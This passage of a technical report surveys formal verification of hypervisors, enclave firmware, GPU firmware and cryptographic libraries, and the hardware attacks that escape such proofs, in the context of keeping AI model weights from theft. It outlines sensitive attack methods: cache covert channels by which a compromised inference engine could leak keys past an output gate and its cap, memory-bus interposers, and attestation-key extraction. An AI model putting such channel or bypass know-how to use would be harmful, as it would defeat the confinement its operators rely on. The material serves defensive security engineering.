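A hypervisor with machine-checked proofs already runs in a public cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released it in June 2026 on servers with 192-core processors, while seL4's proofs cover only a single core. AWS's proofs do not yet cover the code that manages devices such as GPUs. Firmware from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA also remains in the TCB of a typical AI server.

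### Why verifying part of Hyper-V was not enough

An earlier project, Verisoft-XT, initially tried to verify an existing commercial hypervisor, Microsoft's Hyper-V (*Secure System Virtualization*, 2020). It used VCC, a tool that checks C code against annotations in the source. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that VCC has been used to verify 20% of Hyper-V, with no proof of security for the whole hypervisor.

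Verifying only part of a conventional hypervisor provides disproportionately little security. All the code runs with the same privileges, so an error in any unverified function can overwrite data that a verified function relies on. A developer who can verify only part of the code must first isolate that part from the rest.

### A small core that owns the page tables

Li and colleagues did this for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Together, KVM and Linux have more than two million lines of code. The researchers split them into a small trusted core, KCore, and an untrusted remainder, KServ, which includes the Linux kernel. They call the result SeKVM.

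KCore runs in the processor's hypervisor mode and KServ in a less privileged one. KCore alone controls the page tables, which determine which physical memory KServ and each virtual machine can reach. It also controls the equivalent tables for devices, and saves a virtual machine's registers before KServ runs. KServ does the complicated work, such as scheduling, choosing which memory to allocate and running device drivers.

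Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, describe what happens when a virtual machine needs another page of memory:

1. KServ proposes a free page.
2. KCore checks that no other virtual machine owns it and that no device belonging to KServ or another virtual machine can access it.
3. KCore removes the page from KServ's page table.
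4. KCore records the virtual machine as the owner and adds the page to its table.

When the virtual machine shuts down, KCore erases the page before giving it back. It also flushes the erased page from the processor's cache to main memory, because an attacker could otherwise bypass the cache and read the old data.

These steps ensure that each page has at most one owner and that no owner's page table contains another owner's page. The researchers used this rule to prove noninterference between virtual machines, and between each virtual machine and KServ. The theorem holds for any behaviour of KServ, so an attacker who takes over the Linux kernel can stop a virtual machine but cannot read its private memory.

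Such a proof is harder when the machine has several processor cores. Suppose KCore should add page 100 to a virtual machine's table, but faulty code adds page 101 and then corrects it. The final table is right, so the code would pass an ordinary refinement proof. But before the correction, another core running the same virtual machine could read page 101, which might contain another customer's secrets. Li and colleagues therefore required the specification to include every intermediate change that another core could see.

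Their noninterference proofs exposed bugs that a proof of functional correctness alone would have missed, because the specification itself was insecure. When KServ allocated a 2 MB block of memory, for example, KCore checked the ownership of only the first of its 512 pages. A compromised KServ could have used the other 511 to reach a virtual machine's data.

KCore has 3,800 lines of C and assembly, plus about 10,000 lines from a verified cryptography library. The proof has 32,700 lines in Coq (since renamed Rocq), roughly nine for each line of KCore outside the library. Splitting KVM took one person-year, and the proof took another two. Linux changes constantly, so it is a large practical advantage that moving from Linux 4.18 to 5.4 required changes to fewer than 100 lines of KServ and none to KCore or the proofs.

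On an Arm server with eight cores, most applications under SeKVM ran less than 10% slower than without virtualisation, similar to ordinary KVM. Bulk network sending slowed the most relative to KVM, because the virtual machine had to call KCore to share memory for every packet.

SeKVM is a research prototype. Its proof assumes correct hardware, a correct compiler and a secure starting state, and it does not cover side channels. The researchers also did not connect their proofs about C code with those about assembly, or with the cryptography library's own proofs.

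### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS made a similar split in a commercial product. Its Nitro Hypervisor had isolated customers' virtual machines since 2017, but it also contained device drivers and business logic, and its designers had not planned for verification. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that engineers moved the isolation logic into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still creates and schedules virtual machines, but it has fewer privileges and must call the engine for any operation that touches the machines' data.

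The engine is always on for servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own Arm processor. Its proofs, like seL4's, use Isabelle. They had about 260,000 lines when Mulligan (2025) announced them in *Nitro Isolation Engine* in December 2025, and 330,000 by the release. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, an ordinary laptop could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour.

The engineers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust that omits features that are hard to reason about. Each function has a contract that states what must hold before it runs and what will hold afterwards. The proof method works backwards through the code to find the weakest condition under which each operation is safe. For an addition, the condition is that the sum does not overflow. The faulty toy gate would fail this check because nothing guarantees that `sent + n` fits into 32 bits.

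Contracts also cover requests the engine should refuse. If a running virtual processor tries to turn itself on, the engine must return the error code `AlreadyOn` and leave everything else unchanged.

For confidentiality, AWS proved a step-by-step form of noninterference. If two machine states look the same to an observer before a step, they look the same afterwards. If this holds for every step, it holds for any sequence of steps. The theorem makes an exception for information that a virtual machine is allowed to release.

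AWS's descriptions of the proof's coverage have changed. Mulligan's announcement said that functional correctness covered all operations. At the release, Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* limited this to the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026), the AWS verification team, add power management, various utility calls and part of the code for handling faults. They list PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller as future work. InfoQ's (2026) description of the engine as providing "mathematically proven isolation" is true only of the operations covered so far.

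The missing device code matters more for an AI server than for the general-purpose servers on which AWS released the engine. GPUs connect through PCI Express, so this code would presumably assign a GPU to a virtual machine and prevent the GPU from accessing memory outside that virtual machine.

The proofs also assume correct hardware and a correct Rust compiler. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) avoids the compiler assumption for the small xv6 kernel by verifying its compiled code, but does not prove noninterference. AWS used separate tools to verify the locks that coordinate the engine's work on different cores. It plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until then, customers have to rely on AWS's account of what it has proved.

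### A protected virtual machine can still leak

SeKVM and the Nitro engine protect a virtual machine from the software around it, but confining an inference engine requires preventing the virtual machine from leaking its own data.

Neither theorem rules out a compromised virtual machine revealing its own secrets. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, and SeKVM has a call that lets a virtual machine share its memory with KServ. Virtual machines need this call for ordinary input and output, and the proof assumes that they encrypt anything sensitive first. An attacker who took over vLLM and the Linux kernel beneath it could use the call to share the pages containing the weights. AWS's theorem makes an exception for permitted releases, so there too the virtual machine is responsible for what it sends.

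A small core could still enforce confinement. The developer would put the inference engine and the output gate in separate virtual machines, give the engine no network device, and let it share memory only with the gate. The core already controls the necessary tables, so this should take little extra code. But the specification would need a new rule, and someone would have to prove that the core enforces it. On a rented server, only the cloud provider could make this change.

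The Nitro engine may be useful sooner for a key-release service, which needs no GPU. A developer could run the service in a rented virtual machine, and the proofs would help protect the key from other customers and the rest of AWS's hypervisor. The developer would still have to secure the software inside the virtual machine. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists keeping model weights from operators as an aim for AI workloads, but the current theorems do not cover a complete inference server.

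### Verified monitors for enclaves

Confidential computing needs a similar core to separate protected memory from the host. Komodo, a research system from 2017, showed that a small verified program could do much of what Intel's early enclaves did in hardware. Its developers wrote it for Arm processors and proved its functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity. However, Li and colleagues list Komodo among verified systems whose hardware models omit common features of cloud servers, such as page tables shared between cores and write-back caches.

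Arm later made the split part of its confidential computing architecture. A firmware component, the Realm Management Monitor, controls the page tables of protected virtual machines, while the untrusted hypervisor still allocates memory and schedules work. Researchers from Columbia University and Arm used Coq to verify an early prototype. A developer would need to check how far those proofs apply to the version on a particular server.

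VeriSMo addresses a different problem, that of the large operating system inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. AMD's hardware provides several privilege levels within the virtual machine. VeriSMo runs at the highest, so it can protect itself from the Linux kernel below. Its developers wrote it in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool that sends most proof steps to an automated solver. A module in this position could keep the weights' key from a compromised Linux kernel, as the candidate specification requires. It would still depend on AMD's hardware and firmware.

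Atmosphere is a microkernel built with the same language and tool, and it has a proof of functional correctness. It runs on x86, the processor family for which seL4 has its weakest proofs. Like VeriSMo, it is a research system, and neither proof covers a GPU driver.

Researchers have also verified code that produces attestation reports. De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues built *PARseL*, an attestation service that runs on seL4. An earlier design gave one process both the signing key and control over all the device's memory, so an error in that process could break seL4's isolation. PARseL moves network communication into an untrusted process and measures each program once, at startup, after which only a small signing process needs the key.

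PARseL proves that its trusted code is memory-safe and functionally correct, and that the code's timing and memory accesses do not depend on the key. The system runs on one core of an embedded board, and updating any program requires a reboot. Neither restriction would matter much for a dedicated key-release machine.

### The enclave firmware that servers use today

For most confidential virtual machines in data centres, Intel or AMD supplies the code that does KCore's job. Intel's TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machines and manages their private page tables. AMD divides the work between firmware on a separate security processor and hardware that checks page ownership.

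A developer should treat this firmware as unproved unless the maker can produce an isolation theorem with its assumptions listed. Gu and colleagues cite a long series of security flaws in both companies' technologies, which required updates to firmware and to the processors' internal code.

### How far NVIDIA's proofs go

NVIDIA uses formal verification in some of its firmware. *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra* (Ochem, 2020) dates NVIDIA's interest in SPARK to 2018. SPARK is a restricted form of the programming language Ada, with tools that can prove properties of a program. Most public information about NVIDIA's use of SPARK comes from AdaCore, which sells those tools, though AdaCore quotes NVIDIA's staff.

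NVIDIA has good reason to want proofs. Each of its GPUs contains tens of small control processors, according to AdaCore, and testing may miss an error in the code for any of them. NVIDIA's security lead, Rohrer, told AdaCore that "testing security is pretty much impossible" because it is hard to know when testing is complete.

AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era* describes two levels of proof. For its most critical components, NVIDIA proves that the code has no runtime errors, such as overflows or out-of-bounds array accesses. For root-of-trust applications, which check that a device starts with genuine firmware, it also proves that the code conforms to a specification.

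Proving that firmware has no runtime errors eliminates many of the flaws that attackers use to take it over, but it does not show that secrets stay confidential. A function could copy a session key into memory that the host can read without causing a runtime error. The second level could rule this out, but only if the specification forbids it.

The firmware on the three security processors that protect a confidential GPU is closed-source, so outsiders cannot read the specifications or tell which parts NVIDIA has verified. NVIDIA has published its process for developing software in SPARK, but that process is designed to meet ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. The standard covers dangerous malfunctions, so following it would not show that a GPU keeps weights secret.

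NVIDIA could apply KVM's split to the GPU. A small verified core would control the GPU's protected memory and session keys, and the much larger resource manager would run without access to either. This may require changes to the hardware as well as the firmware, and only NVIDIA can make them.

### The management controller

Gu and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker who changes a GPU's configuration through the server's management controller. An ordinary controller runs a lot of software, and the server's owner often cannot inspect all of it.

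AWS replaced much of this with its own hardware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes cards that run purpose-built firmware and are physically separate from the server's main board. According to Wilson (2026), AWS has proved correctness properties of the early boot firmware and of the Nitro Controller component that receives commands. So at least parts of a management system are small enough to verify. These proofs do not help a developer who buys standard servers, for whom disconnecting the controller is the better option.

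### Coverage by layer

In this table, "deployed" means that people use the verified version outside research, though not necessarily to protect model weights.

| Layer | Status | Strongest evidence | Main gap for an AI server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microkernel | Proved and deployed | seL4 | Many cores, x86 virtual machines and GPU memory access |
| Cloud hypervisor's isolation core | Partly proved and deployed | Nitro Isolation Engine | PCI devices, interrupt controller and confinement |
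| Linux's KVM | Proved in research | SeKVM | Current Linux versions, x86 and confinement |
| Arm enclave monitor | Proved in research | Komodo and an early Realm Management Monitor | Proofs for the version in use |
| Security module inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Proved in research | VeriSMo | AMD's firmware and the GPU driver |
| Attestation service | Proved in research | PARseL | Server and GPU attestation |
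| Intel's and AMD's enclave firmware | Treat as unproved | Depends on what the maker can show | A theorem covering isolation |
| GPU firmware | Partly proved, but closed | NVIDIA's use of SPARK | A secrecy theorem that outsiders can inspect |
| Boot firmware and management controller | Partly proved at AWS; treat as unproved elsewhere | AWS's boot firmware and Nitro Controller | Proofs for standard servers |
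| Weight loader and output gate | Unproved | Small enough to verify | A finished design, specification and proof |
| Guest Linux, GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch and vLLM | Unproved | None for the whole stack | Confinement, to remove them from the TCB for secrecy |

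## How well verified is the cryptography that protects stored and transmitted weights?

Kernels and hypervisors protect weights inside a machine, but only encryption protects them on disks and network cables. Developers can now get formally verified code for nearly every algorithm this requires. The proofs cover less of the protocol that distributes the keys, and they assume that the algorithms are hard to break.

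### From the stored file to the GPU

A developer would normally encrypt each weight file with its own data key, a random 256-bit number, then encrypt that data key with a master key and store the result next to the file. The master key stays in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that uses keys on request but does not reveal them. A thief who obtains one data key can read only one file. To change the master key, the developer only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte data key instead of a terabyte of weights.

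To load the model, an enclave sends the encrypted data key with its attestation report, and the module re-encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key. That public key has to be inside the signed report, or an attacker could attach their own key to a genuine report. Many modules cannot check attestation reports, so software on an ordinary server checks them and instructs the module. If the module gives that software the decrypted data key, an attacker could also steal the key from the server's memory.

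The loading program then decrypts the file in chunks, typically with AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and adds a 16-byte tag that reveals tampering. A program should not use decrypted data before checking its tag, so if a terabyte file had only one tag, the loader would have to hold the whole file before using any of it. AES-GCM also cannot encrypt more than about 64 GiB in one operation. A terabyte file split into 16 MiB chunks has about 60,000 chunks, and their tags add less than 1 MB in total.

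The tag calculation should include the file's identity, the chunk's position and the number of chunks, so that an attacker who controls the storage can't reorder chunks or mix in old ones. Each chunk needs a different nonce, a number that AES-GCM may use only once with any key. If two chunks were encrypted with the same key and nonce, a thief could combine them to cancel out the encryption, leaving the difference between their plaintexts. The chunk's position can serve as the nonce if every version of the file gets a new data key.

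| Stage | Readable keys | Plaintext weights |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting a finished model | Data key in the encrypting machine, master key in the module | In the encrypting machine |
| Storage and transfer | Master key in the module | None |
| Key release | Data key in the module, then in the enclave | None |
| Loading | Data key in the enclave, session keys in the enclave and the GPU | One chunk at a time in the enclave, the rest in GPU memory |
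| Inference | Session keys in the enclave and the GPU | In GPU memory |

The loading row applies to a loader that erases each chunk after sending it to the GPU. Ordinary software may leave a full copy of the weights in the virtual machine's memory. The loader can also erase the data key when it finishes, but it must request the key again after a restart.

### Three properties of one routine

Cryptographers try to prove three properties of cryptographic code: memory safety, functional correctness and timing that does not depend on secrets. This simplified routine decrypts one chunk of a file. `info` holds the file's identity and the chunk's position, and `keystream` produces the bytes that AES-GCM combines with the data.

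```
open(key, nonce, info, data, tag, out):
    expected = compute_tag(key, nonce, info, data)
    for i = 0 to 15:
        if tag[i] != expected[i]:
            return ERROR
    for i = 0 to length(data) - 1:
        out[i] = data[i] XOR keystream(key, nonce, i)
    return OK
```

Memory safety means the routine stays within its buffers. The second loop writes as many bytes as `data` contains, so it overwrites other memory if `out` is shorter. The proof therefore requires `out` to be at least as long as `data`, and whoever writes a program that calls the routine must prove that it is.

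Functional correctness means the routine returns the plaintext defined by the AES-GCM standard if the tag is right, and an error otherwise. Suppose the first loop stopped at 14 and ignored the tag's last byte. The routine would accept every valid chunk and reject almost every random tag, so testers could easily miss the fault. A proof would fail because the standard requires all 16 bytes to match.

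The routine as printed can satisfy both properties and still leak through its timing, because it stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure the timing precisely enough could find a valid tag for a forged chunk one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts. The fix is to compare all 16 bytes, combine the differences and test the result once at the end. Some older implementations of AES had a worse leak. They looked up table values at positions that depended on the key, which let researchers recover keys by observing the processor's cache.

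The timing property is a form of noninterference. Let T(s, p) be the sequence of branches the routine takes and memory addresses it accesses when run with secrets s and public inputs p. The routine is "constant-time" if T(s, p) = T(s′, p) for all s, s′ and p, except that T may depend on whether the tag was correct, which the caller learns anyway.

### Verified libraries and their gaps

HACL* is a library written in F*, a programming language that supports proofs, and translated into C. EverCrypt extends it with assembly code and a common interface. The company Cryspen develops libcrux in Rust and verifies much of it by translating the code into F*. Amazon instead verified optimised code in its existing library, AWS-LC.

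For AWS-LC, *verified cryptographic code for everybody* describes a proof in two stages, neither of which covers timing. The tool SAW first converts the program into a formula, which succeeds only if the program has no undefined behaviour, such as an out-of-bounds access. SAW then compares the formula with a specification. Solvers can often do this automatically, but they could not handle the optimisations in AES-256-GCM and the hash function SHA-384, so the engineers guided the proof with rewriting rules.

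The table lists algorithms relevant to storing weights and releasing keys. X25519 uses elliptic curves to let two computers agree on a secret. ML-KEM does the same with mathematics designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

| Library | Relevant algorithms with proofs | Timing | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* and EverCrypt | AES-GCM, ChaCha20-Poly1305 (an alternative to AES-GCM), X25519, SHA-2 | Proved | Firefox, Linux and Python use parts |
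| AWS-LC | AES-256-GCM, SHA-384 | Outside the two-stage proof | AWS |
| s2n-bignum | Elliptic-curve arithmetic in assembly, including X25519 | A design rule for all the code | AWS-LC |
| libcrux | ML-KEM | Checked in the source code | Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH use its ML-KEM |

Larger companies are extending this coverage. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces verified versions of ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. In May 2026, Apple published its corecrypto library with the tools and proofs it used to check the code. Corecrypto runs on more than 2.5 billion devices, according to Privacy Guides' *Apple Publishes Source Code for Their Cryptography on GitHub* (2026).

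A library with verified algorithms still contains a lot of unverified code. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises a paper by the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who criticises projects for implying that their proofs cover more than they do. The proofs often don't cover the compiler, the operating system or the code connecting an algorithm to the rest of a program. The specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reported an incorrect rounding constant in libcrux's specification for ML-KEM.

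Proofs may also cover a slower version of an algorithm than the one a server runs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes AI-written proofs for curve25519-dalek, a library used in Signal. The proofs cover the library's portable code but not the SIMD versions that a fast server would normally run, which process several values at once.

Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library announced in November, avoids this gap by verifying the assembly code for each processor family. Maintainers of established cryptographic libraries used language models to write the whole library, including the proofs. It supports six processor families and every algorithm in Python's widely used cryptography package, with proofs of all three properties. It is only days old, so developers have good reason to wait for outside review.

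Even if the loader used a verified library, CUDA's transfers to the GPU would still use OpenSSL, most of which has not been formally verified. A developer could probably substitute verified routines, since researchers have already loaded their own version of OpenSSL, but the code at the GPU's end would remain closed-source.

### AlphaProof Code

Even if every algorithm is correct, a program can combine them badly, for instance by accepting an old message or the wrong person's key. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by proving security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The paper describes its proofs as the first to connect protocol-level guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

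The proofs are about machine code for 64-bit Arm processors, so they don't depend on the Rust compiler. The work had four parts:

1. Researchers and several AI models wrote Signal's security goals as specifications in Lean, and people reviewed every one.
2. A formal model defined what each Arm instruction does.
3. AI agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon wrote the proofs.
4. Lean's kernel, its proof checker, accepted a proof only if it established the approved specification.

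The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions. Those 26,000 lines are more than twice the size of the seL4 kernel's source code, and an error in them could make the result meaningless.

The project took four weeks. Only six months earlier, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) had reported that AI handled routine steps well but people still had to find loop invariants, the facts that remain true on every pass through a loop.

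The ten theorems cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys afterwards. They establish four main properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an outsider cannot learn the secret that the two sides agree on.
- Authentication: a message comes from the person it appears to come from.
- Forward secrecy: stealing a current key does not expose earlier messages.
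- Post-compromise security: the conversation becomes secure again after a temporary break-in.

Some of the proofs are symbolic, which means they treat the cryptography as perfect. The attacker can read, block and replay messages but can open an encrypted one only with the right key. Computational proofs are more realistic. They treat messages as bits and the attacker as a program with limited computing power. Their conclusions usually have this form:

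chance of breaking the protocol ≤ combined chance of breaking its building blocks + a very small number.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. Only a symbolic proof covers a future attacker with a quantum computer, and it establishes only handshake secrecy. This limits the protection of weights because a state could record encrypted traffic now and try to break it years later.

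The verified program was a small command-line harness linked to libsignal, covering one-to-one conversations. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation, use across several devices, and side channels among the exclusions. Because side channels are excluded, the theorems do not include the timing property.

The team also restored two old bugs in test copies of the program. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. It found no new flaws in the current code it covered. Signal has a separate public project, which Lean FRO (2026) calls Signal Shot, with the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers to verify the protocol and its Rust code.

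### Applying the method to key release

A key-release protocol is simpler than Signal because it has one request and one reply, with no long conversation in which the keys keep changing. The same method could plausibly prove this theorem about the compiled service:

*If the service releases a data key, only an enclave running approved software can read the reply.*

The theorem should also cover an attacker who records the reply and breaks into the server later. This requires the enclave to use a new key pair for each request and to erase the private key afterwards. The service should include a fresh random number in each exchange and require the report to contain it, so that nobody can reuse an old report whose private key has leaked.

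Much of the cryptography already has proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) combines verified ML-KEM, AES-GCM and hash functions into HPKE, a standard way to encrypt a message with someone's public key. The service could use HPKE to encrypt the data key for the enclave. Someone would still have to write the specification carefully, because *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that an AI-written program with a transposed key derivation passed every proof obligation.

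The Signal proofs exclude key generation, but an attacker who can predict the enclave's random numbers can calculate its private key and read the reply. The developer would also have to assume that the hardware's signing key is safe and that the approved software is trustworthy. If either assumption is false, the service could follow its specification and still send the key to a thief.

The existing proofs also can't yet be combined on one processor. seL4's proofs extend to the compiled kernel on 64-bit RISC-V but not on 64-bit Arm, while AlphaProof Code has a model of 64-bit Arm. A developer who wants proofs about machine code throughout would need to extend seL4's compiled-kernel proofs to Arm or AlphaProof Code to RISC-V. seL4's proofs are in Isabelle and the Signal proofs are in Lean, so people would also have to check that the results from one match the assumptions of the other.

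### Correct code and weak algorithms

A proof that a program implements AES correctly does not show that AES is hard to break. Nobody has proved that it is. Confidence in AES comes from more than two decades of failed attempts to break it, and AI has reduced the effort such attempts take.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks found mostly by the company's Mythos Preview model, at a cost of about $100,000 each. One was against HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which human experts had reviewed for two years as a candidate for a US standard. In 60 hours the model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for its smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. A verified implementation would have been just as vulnerable, because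 the flaw was in the algorithm that the proof would have used as its specification.

The other attack targeted a weakened form of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but remained impractical, since the attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the same key. It doesn't threaten full AES-128. AES-256, the usual choice for weights, has 14 rounds. HAWK was not in use, so neither attack required changes to deployed systems.

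In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the American standards agency. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

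The government's December 2 warnings were not entirely consistent. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), a joint notice from three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

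NIST's post-quantum standards replace methods for agreeing on keys and signing messages, not ciphers such as AES. The advice to adopt them is therefore evidence, but not proof, that AES-encrypted weight files remain safe and that the key exchange used to release their keys is weaker. A thief who had copied an encrypted file and recorded the reply releasing its key could read the weights if he broke that exchange, even if the algorithm had been replaced after he made the recording.

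A developer can reduce this risk by combining X25519 with ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. Using ML-KEM alone would be less cautious because it is newer than X25519 and, like HAWK, based on lattices. However, Anthropic found that the HAWK attack does not carry over to other lattice schemes. If the key service and the inference servers are in the same building, staff could instead install a shared AES key on each machine by hand and avoid public-key encryption for key release.

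Attestation signatures are harder to replace because the developer would have to wait for the chip makers to supply a new signature method. Intel's TDX, AMD's confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA's H100 use elliptic-curve signatures to show that an attestation report is genuine. If the undisclosed weaknesses allowed an attacker to forge these signatures, the attacker could pose as an approved enclave and request the data key, and even a verified key service would release it.

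## What do software proofs leave to the hardware?

Every proof described so far is about a mathematical model of a computer. Real computers leak information through timing, malfunction when someone tampers with them, and sometimes differ from the model because the model contains a mistake. An attacker can use any of these gaps to steal weights from a machine whose software is fully verified. Researchers have forged attestation reports for Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

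### Leaks through a shared cache

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small memories much faster than main memory. Programs that share a processor usually share its caches. Suppose an inference engine and a key-handling program take turns on one core. The engine fills part of the cache with its own data and waits. If the key-handling program then uses memory that maps to the same part, its data pushes the engine's data out. The engine's next read takes longer, and the delay reveals which memory the other program used. This breaks no access rule, because the engine reads only its own memory.

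Constant-time code protects an honest program from this because the addresses it uses do not depend on its secrets, but it does not help when two malicious programs cooperate. A compromised engine could signal a 1 by using part of the cache and a 0 by leaving it alone. A compromised network driver could recover the bits by timing its own reads, then send them out, bypassing the output gate and its cap. At one bit per switch and 1,000 switches a second, a 256-bit key would leak in about a quarter of a second, while the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about 250 years. But a cache has many parts, so a real channel could carry far more than one bit per switch.

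The kernel therefore has to close the channel. Sison describes three measures for doing this on seL4, together called time protection:

- Partitioning: the kernel gives each domain its own part of the larger caches outside the core.
- Flushing: when the processor switches domains, the kernel resets the small caches and other temporary state inside the core to fixed contents.
- Padding: the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before the next domain starts. Otherwise, the length of the flush could itself reveal what the previous domain had done.

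Researchers built and tested these measures on Arm and x86 in 2019, then moved them to a RISC-V processor with extra hardware support. The proof is much less advanced. The seL4 researchers published a formal definition of time protection in 2023, and in July 2026 they were still proving that the kernel's abstract specification satisfies it. Among other things, they have to show that the kernel's references to objects never lead outside a fixed set of memory addresses. They then have to extend the result to the C code.

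That proof covers only domains that do not communicate, but an output gate must receive data from the engine. If the two share a page of memory, the gate's reads and writes change the cache's contents, which the engine can detect by timing its own accesses. This leaks information from the gate to the engine, which is dangerous if the gate's domain also holds a key. Copying data between separate pages avoids the problem but is slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared pages wastes space. Sison's group also tried to push the shared data out of the cache by loading other data, but information still leaked. The group is now using an experimental RISC-V design whose cache can flush one partition at a time.

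Until such hardware is available, putting the gate on its own machine avoids the shared cache. The gate should also release answers at fixed intervals so the engine cannot signal through their timing.

### Attacks on enclaves that need only software

Time protection works only if flushing and partitioning remove every trace of a secret, and processors can keep traces in undocumented places. AMD's processors, for example, use a short hash of data's address to predict where the data sits in the innermost cache. *SKYFALL* describes how an attacker who controls the host can choose an address with the same hash as a secret's address and recover the secret. The researchers used this method to extract both data from AMD confidential virtual machines and decrypted microcode, the processor's internal code.

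The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports three more side-channel flaws, which could expose one program's data to another inside the same virtual machine. Customers had to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart their machines.

Other attacks target the components that set up the enclave. AMD's security processor normally fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. *Mior* (2026) redirects that processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The setup checks pass, but the real protections remain uninitialised. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation report. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes running attack code on the security processor of AMD's older Milan chips and extracting the secret seed used to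 derive their attestation keys.

### Attacks through the memory bus

An attacker with physical access can make a processor miscalculate by briefly disturbing its voltage or clock. If the disturbance hit the toy gate's comparison, the gate might release any number of bytes. The gate's proof would still be valid, but it assumes that the processor compares numbers correctly.

The main physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 were simpler. The attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that records the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. They built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

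Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of a table that Intel's signing program uses. They then watched which entries appeared while the program signed a report, and each entry revealed a few bits of the signing key. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine using a single signature.

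Researchers have extracted signing keys from constant-time OpenSSL code inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. The usual constant-time theorem shows that secrets don't affect branches or memory addresses, but a repeated ciphertext reveals that the program has stored the same value again. A developer would have to prove a stronger property to rule out this leak.

A second weakness is that the processor can't tell whether the encrypted data it reads is current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with an interposer that makes the memory module discard selected writes. The processor later reads the old data, which decrypts normally. On Intel machines, the attack switched a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forged attestation reports.

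| Attack | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| SKYFALL | Control of the host's software | Data from AMD confidential virtual machines |
| Mior | Control of the host's software | AMD virtual machines' memory and attestation |
| Milan seed extraction | Control of the host's software | The seed behind an AMD chip's attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Interposer on older DDR4 memory | Secrets from enclaves |
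| TEE.fail | Interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the host | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside AMD virtual machines |
| DDRop | Interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the host | Intel attestation, and the freshness of Intel and AMD memory |

The vendors generally fix flaws that software alone can exploit. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* announces firmware updates for a memory-routing flaw on some Zen 5 processors. However, AMD classes some such techniques as known and out of scope in *TDXRay*, its response to a tool that traces which memory an Intel confidential virtual machine uses.

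Intel and AMD also exclude memory interposer attacks from their security guarantees. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers resisted such attacks, but they supported only 512 MB of protected memory, compared with 1 TB on servers.

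### A state attacker in the data centre

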